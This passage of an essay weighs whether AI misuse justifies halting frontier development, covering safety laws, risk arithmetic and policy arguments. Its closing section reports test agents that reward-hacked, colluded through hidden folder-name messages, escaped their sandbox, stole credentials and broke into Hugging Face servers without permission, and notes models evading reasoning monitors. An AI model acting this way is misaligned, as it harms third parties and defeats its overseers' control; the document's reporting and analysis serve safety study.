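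OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but an employee could still misuse it or an intruder could steal it. Anthropic's policy only partly covers internal models. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but this requirement applies only to risks from the model acting against its developer's wishes or automating research. OpenAI's framework covers internal models more broadly, because its Critical rules apply during development whether or not the company plans a release.

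The doubts that Axios describes are mainly about controlling the models themselves, which access controls can't do.

### State laws that require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it also discourages strong ones, because a developer that committed to halting training would run a legal risk that a developer with a vaguer framework would avoid.

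Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Very little of the misuse that developers have publicly reported would qualify. Misuse qualifies only if a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage in specified ways, such as through a biological weapon. The group in Yemen asked for help with a conventional rocket and its test failed, so Anthropic would not have had to report the case under this part of the law.

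New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. The 72-hour deadline would help officials warn other potential victims, but a report filed at the deadline would come too late to stop an intrusion that takes three hours.

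A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as a company's claim that it follows its own rules on safeguards.

None of the three laws automatically blocks a release or stops training after a misuse incident. They rely on publicity, fines and the companies' own frameworks. If a company's framework doesn't require a halt, a state can't bring one about by enforcing it.

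### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers far more misuse than California's. It includes one person's death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

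Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to enforce these duties. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, and fine a developer that refuses. Withdrawal would remove the model from one large market but would not stop the developer from training a stronger one.

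The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way of meeting the Act's duties, covers training. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, agree to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic therefore remains committed in Europe to a version of the rule it removed from its own policy. The European version is also flexible, because each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can question them.

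### Federal proposals, from blocked releases to a ban

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a model without a fixed rule for what its developer should have done. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An incident involving one model could then count against the developer's next one, because the regulator could ask what had changed.

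The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability rule would suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in better than a theft in which the model did what a criminal asked.

The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes closer to a halt than anything in the other two bills. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If the gap AISI measured in hacking holds, by then open-weight models will have matched today's best closed models for about a year.

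Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, without requiring a misuse incident first. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the Act would also cover existing systems. If so, the Act would go beyond halting development.

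| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest consequence for a model or its developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Report, and fines for breaking the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Report, and fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Required safeguards, or withdrawal from the EU market |
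| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Blocked release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Blocked release, and limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Halt, with or without an incident |

A regulator with the power to block models would still need to learn about misuse before it caused a catastrophe. California's threshold for reports is so high that officials might hear of a weapons project only after an attack. Developers already describe many smaller cases in threat reports, which they publish when they choose. If they had to send the most serious cases to a regulator promptly, including those in which a safeguard failed but nobody was hurt, it would take little extra work and give the regulator some evidence for deciding whether to block the next model.

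## Whether misuse that cannot be fully contained justifies a halt

No developer's safeguards stop all misuse, so a regulator deciding whether to block the next model has to judge how much will get through. Probability theory helps show which figures matter to that judgment, though it can't supply them.

### Layers, repeated tries and other models

Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous request in 20, and investigators then fail to close the account in time in one case out of five. If the two controls fail independently, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, so two modest controls together stop 99 attempts in 100.

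Identity checks help mainly by limiting how often someone can try. If each try independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1 per cent, an actor who makes five tries with each of 20 false identities has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If identity checks limit the actor to two identities, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, even if the other controls are no better.

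Real attempts are rarely independent, and a blocked actor may be able to use another model. The table shows how the chance of at least one success changes under other assumptions, all of which are invented.

| Assumption | 20 identities (100 tries) | 2 identities (10 tries) |
|---|---|---|
| Each try has an independent 1% chance | 63% | 10% |
| Investigators have no records, so each try has a 5% chance | Over 99% | 40% |
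| One actor in ten has a method that works on 10% of tries, and the others have none | 10% | 7% |
| The chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure | Over 99% | 43% |
| Each try has a 1% chance, and half of the actors who fail succeed with another model | 82% | 55% |

The lack of records is similar to the virology platform's zero-retention access. Without investigators, only the classifier can catch misuse, and two identities are enough to give a misuser a 40 per cent chance of success.

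If only one actor in ten has a working method, the overall risk is much lower, even though the average chance of success per try is still 1 per cent. Identity checks also achieve less, because someone with such a method has a 65 per cent chance of success within ten tries. The bird flu researcher, who apparently never got past the filters, may have been one of the actors without a method. If even 500 of the researcher's thousands of messages had been independent tries, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them failed would have been under 1 per cent.

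Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the simple formula predicts. They also learn from each other. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, many unconnected people can use it the same day, so a long period without serious misuse is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if every attacker had to find their own jailbreak.

To account for displacement to other models, let *P* be the chance that an actor succeeds with the guarded model and *q* the chance that an actor who fails there succeeds with another. The total chance of success is 1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*). If *q* is one half, identity checks lower the total by 27 percentage points, compared with 54 if *q* is zero. If *q* is one, even perfect controls on the guarded model don't lower the total.

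A halt would not change *p* or *n* for models already on sale. It would change only how much harm a later successful misuse could do, and the value of that change depends on how much of the harm is due to AI.

### Counting only the harm that AI adds

If a criminal could have done the same damage with a search engine, the crime is a poor reason to stop developing AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. The paper is about open-weight models, but the reasoning applies to any model. If a group has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack without the model and a 3 per cent chance with it, the marginal risk is one percentage point.

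Their method, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, has six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

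Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have since made a broader case against drastic restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they advocate resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, develops the argument. It says that a policy of keeping dangerous models scarce has a single point of failure, because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it, while resilience spreads the defences across society.

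Their best example is the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and tested software automatically. Some of the testing tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but they helped defenders more because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not an attacker used AI.

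Kapoor and Narayanan also object that restricting developers burdens people who haven't done the harm. They recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Both essays argue that society can use ordinary defences to manage the misuse that bans and filters don't stop, without halting AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

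Judging each release by its marginal risk can hide the total risk, because the baseline moves. If five companies in turn release models that each add one percentage point to an attacker's chances, every company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have added five points. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, would make the total visible.

The history of computer worms, programs that spread by themselves, offers some support to both sides. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* describes how individual hackers regularly infected thousands to tens of millions of systems between 1998 and 2005. Better security has since made this much harder, which is a success for resilience, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.

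But GovAI also concludes that the main obstacle to a destructive worm is now the skill needed to write elite attack code, and that many people would probably launch one if AI removed that obstacle. WannaCry and NotPetya, two highly destructive attacks of 2017, used code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Both came within two months of the leak. Defenders may have just as little time if a model with Astra's hacking skills becomes available without safeguards.

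### Using controls to buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could soon help terrorists cause catastrophic harm and that society is not ready. She still opposes trying to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. A government that wants to stop people from engineering smallpox has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which more people can afford every year.

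She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Like AISI, Toner would instead treat the delay before a dangerous ability spreads as an adaptation buffer. Defenders could use that time to train the operators of power and water systems, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, and better forecasting so that defenders can start earlier.

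Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. They present it as a complement to controls on the models, because those controls become less able to manage the risk alone as development gets cheaper.

Extra time helps only if defenders use it well, and so far the volunteers who maintain open-source software have not kept up. At the rate they fixed flaws during Project Glasswing's first seven months, they would need about 13 more years to fix those Anthropic had already reported to them, although the public ledger may not include every fix.

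Developers can give defenders a head start by releasing a capability in stages. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers to get Astra's full hacking abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that the model could help defenders while limiting the potential for misuse.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to build. She is pessimistic about how society would fare if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive at once. But halting only frontier development would not lengthen the buffer for abilities that already exist, because developers of open models could continue to catch up. If every developer stopped, abilities that nobody has built yet would arrive later in both closed and open models, so the interval between the two might stay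 the same. Defenders would have more time to prepare for dangers they can already foresee, but they would have to do it without the new model's help.

### When narrower measures are not enough

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a more general way to decide when to restrict an AI capability. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the capability, uses it and causes harm, and others can then respond. They generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, since police and banks can look at what a person has done, while a developer often sees only an ambiguous request.

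In their view, restricting a capability becomes easier to justify when later measures are insufficient, when the potential harm is large, and when the restriction leaves most legitimate use alone. They include filters, identity checks and limits on computing power among such restrictions, as well as measures that change which models developers build. To compare measures, they multiply four ratios:

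The ratio of the harm a restriction prevents to the value lost because of it is the product of four ratios: the number of misuses to the number of uses, the average harm of a misuse to the average value of a use, the share of misuses affected to the share of uses affected, and the average effect on misuses to the average effect on uses.

A result above 1 means the harm the measure prevents outweighs the benefits it blocks. The imaginary filter described earlier caught 95 of 100 weapons requests among 10 million exchanges and wrongly blocked about 5,000 others. If an ordinary exchange is worth ten cents, that filter is worthwhile as long as the average weapons request would cause more than about $5 of harm.

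A halt is much less selective, because it prevents both good and bad uses of the next model. Even if it prevented all the harm, it would be worthwhile only if the average weapons request did more than $10,000 of damage. If the filter would have stopped 95 of the 100 requests anyway, a halt prevents only the other five, which would have to do more than about $200,000 of damage each on average.

If a halt is justified only when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it gives up, few frauds would justify one, but a biological attack might. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $1 million. The case for a halt over misuse therefore depends almost entirely on rare catastrophes, whose probability is the hardest figure to estimate. The calculation also assumes that no rival supplies the missing model. If one does, the halt prevents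 less of the harm while still giving up the benefits.

Anderljung and Hazell argue for targeted restrictions rather than a general halt, and one of their examples shows how a halt on frontier models could fail to prevent misuse. In 2021, two researchers reversed a setting in the drug-discovery program MegaSyn so that it looked for toxic molecules. On a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 within hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A limit on the largest training runs would not have affected a program that small. Anderljung and Hazell would offer such tools only through a filtered online service, require approval for legitimate toxin research, and have custom chemical manufacturers screen orders.

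Their conditions may be hard to apply in time, because a government waiting for proof that filters and other defences are insufficient may not get it until an attack succeeds.

### The claim that controls will fall behind

People who want a halt argue that misuse will get harder to contain as models improve. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, made a version of this argument in early 2026, though not to call for a halt. He said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that models' ability to help hackers has increased far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

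In *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, the campaign group PauseAI recommends forbidding the training of models that can find zero-days. Attackers can use a flaw sooner than defenders can write, release and install a fix, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to find them all. But models that can find zero-days already exist, so a ban would come too late to prevent the first ones. As a fallback, PauseAI proposes that the developer of such a model keep it secure, use it to help maintainers fix flaws, and give them enough time before releasing it. Project Glasswing followed a similar plan, except that Anthropic released a public model of the same class, with safeguards, long before maintainers had caught up.

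The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, wants a global halt and has urged the US government to lead in coordinating it (*Announcing*, 2026). MIRI's main concern is that AI more capable than people at everything could escape human control and cause human extinction, but its *Summary* (2026) also addresses misuse. *Summary* argues that the infrastructure for monitoring a halt would also help against malicious users, and that better defences are unlikely to be enough because biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

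*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a detailed plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, probably makes the best argument for preventing a dangerous model from being built instead of restricting its use afterwards. Before such a model exists, governments only need to control training, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Once it exists, they also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. Bans and filters have to work on every request for as long as anyone can use the model.

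The latest evidence on whether controls fall behind is mixed. In OpenAI's test of hacking jailbreaks, Astra complied with about a fifth as many requests as GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. On these figures, the safeguards improved faster than the model's ability.

Harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of solved challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's hardened network, whereas Astra did so in every completed run. If one successful jailbreak now lets an attacker take over a well-protected company's network instead of a poorly protected one, a fivefold drop in successful jailbreaks may not offset the added harm. Bengio's claim was reasonable when he made it and may be right again for the next model, but it need not hold for every model. Developers could test it by publishing both kinds of figures for every release.

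### Applying the same tests to a halt

If a halt stopped all training today, criminals would still have Kimi K3 and every earlier open model, and could keep improving the software around them. Toner warns that new techniques might suddenly make existing models much better at hacking. Advocates of a halt can answer that this is a reason to stop sooner, since further releases would add models that nobody can withdraw. That is a good argument about future misuse, but a halt would not help the victims of current models.

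Rivals could also catch up with a developer that halts, which was Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its general promise to pause. Advocates of a halt largely accept this objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

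The AI employees' open letter about slowing development eventually had more than 1,300 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to the Future of Life Institute. It asked for tools for slowing development, not an immediate stop.

To bind all developers, Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China with these limits:

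| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | No approval or monitoring |
| Clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Restricted |

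The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in early 2025, took roughly four times as much computing as the limit allows. To verify compliance, governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. People could keep using existing models.

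The restriction on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They include it because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years. If governments limited only the size of training runs, the halt would gradually stop working, so Toner's argument about falling costs applies to a halt as well as to access controls.

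Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that nuclear controls are a good model for AI, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues answer that advanced chips are such a bottleneck, since few companies make them and frontier training needs thousands. Scher and colleagues are right about training frontier models, but Kapoor and Narayanan are right about running models that already exist, which chips do much less to limit. Toner similarly calls chip controls useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest computing clusters.

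A treaty can be useful without being perfect. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that a treaty failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and would also fail with AI. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while dozens of others have the industry to build them and have not. One violation could do more damage to an AI treaty, though, because the violator could publish the weights for everybody.

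Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up beneficial capabilities and the American lead in AI, could expose sensitive information to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their conditions for ending the halt, which might last decades, include strong controls on misuse and on the spread of models, so developers would eventually need effective access controls even under this plan.

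A halt would also delay defensive uses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he says defenders have a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best available models. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew a similar lesson after OpenAI's models broke into his company's systems. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he calls for broad access to AI for every defender. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that Hugging Face had used an open-weight model to work out what was happening.

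Defenders would keep their existing models during a halt, and in cybersecurity those models have already found more flaws than people can fix. Current models are poor at fixing flaws, and stronger ones might help. But if the main shortage is of engineers to check the fixes and organisations to install them, delaying new models would harm defenders less than Pachocki's argument implies.

In biology, advocates say that AI will gain the abilities that help attackers before those that help defenders. The essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that, if AI advances slowly, it will increase the danger well before it is smart enough to reliably prevent the worst pandemics. Scher and colleagues similarly expect a period in which AI can attack critical computer systems before anyone has secured them all. A halt would help most if defenders used it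 to work on measures that don't need better AI, such as DNA screening and protective equipment. Otherwise, the same dangerous period would begin later, with society no better prepared.

Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he does not treat defence as a reason to race. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. His reasons have more to do with what models might do on their own than with malicious customers.

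### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The main one was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test, ExploitGym, required a model to break into software and retrieve hidden text. Many copies of the models, working as agents, attempted the tasks on isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

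The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for another way to get a good score. They had access to an internal store of software packages and discovered they could leave each other messages there in folder names. One agent asked for help, and others answered. Agents also exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet.

On July 10 an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online. The next day, agents used two previously unknown flaws to steal more credentials and run commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

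Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

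Most of the agents already had the hidden text by then, because they had worked out how the test generated it. They had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent got the answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but continued when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

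Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events a day later. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

OpenAI had no customer to identify and no account to ban. Withholding the model would not have prevented the break-in either, since the model was already for internal use only.

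Inside a laboratory, the equivalent of a filter is a program that monitors what agents think and do. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later test, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

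This supports the view that better internal safeguards could have prevented the break-in without a halt. However, OpenAI made these estimates after the break-in, and had already used lessons from it to improve the monitor. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards. Pachocki also warns that OpenAI is gradually losing the ability to rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

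Misuse may also become harder to distinguish from a model acting by itself. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues that people will misuse AI agents by telling them to act autonomously, so the result will look more like an agent misbehaving unprompted. Pachocki expects that a very capable agent with malicious instructions would probably go beyond what its operator intended. Closing the operator's account would cut off an agent that depends on that account, but not one that had stolen other people's API keys or was running on downloaded weights.

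Even if a developer contained every malicious customer, the risk of AI takeover could still be a reason to stop training. MIRI gives this as its main reason for a halt, with misuse as an additional one. Toner, who rejects indefinite restrictions as an answer to misuse, says her argument does not cover AI takeover. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals with new tools, but none of dealing with machines smarter than themselves.
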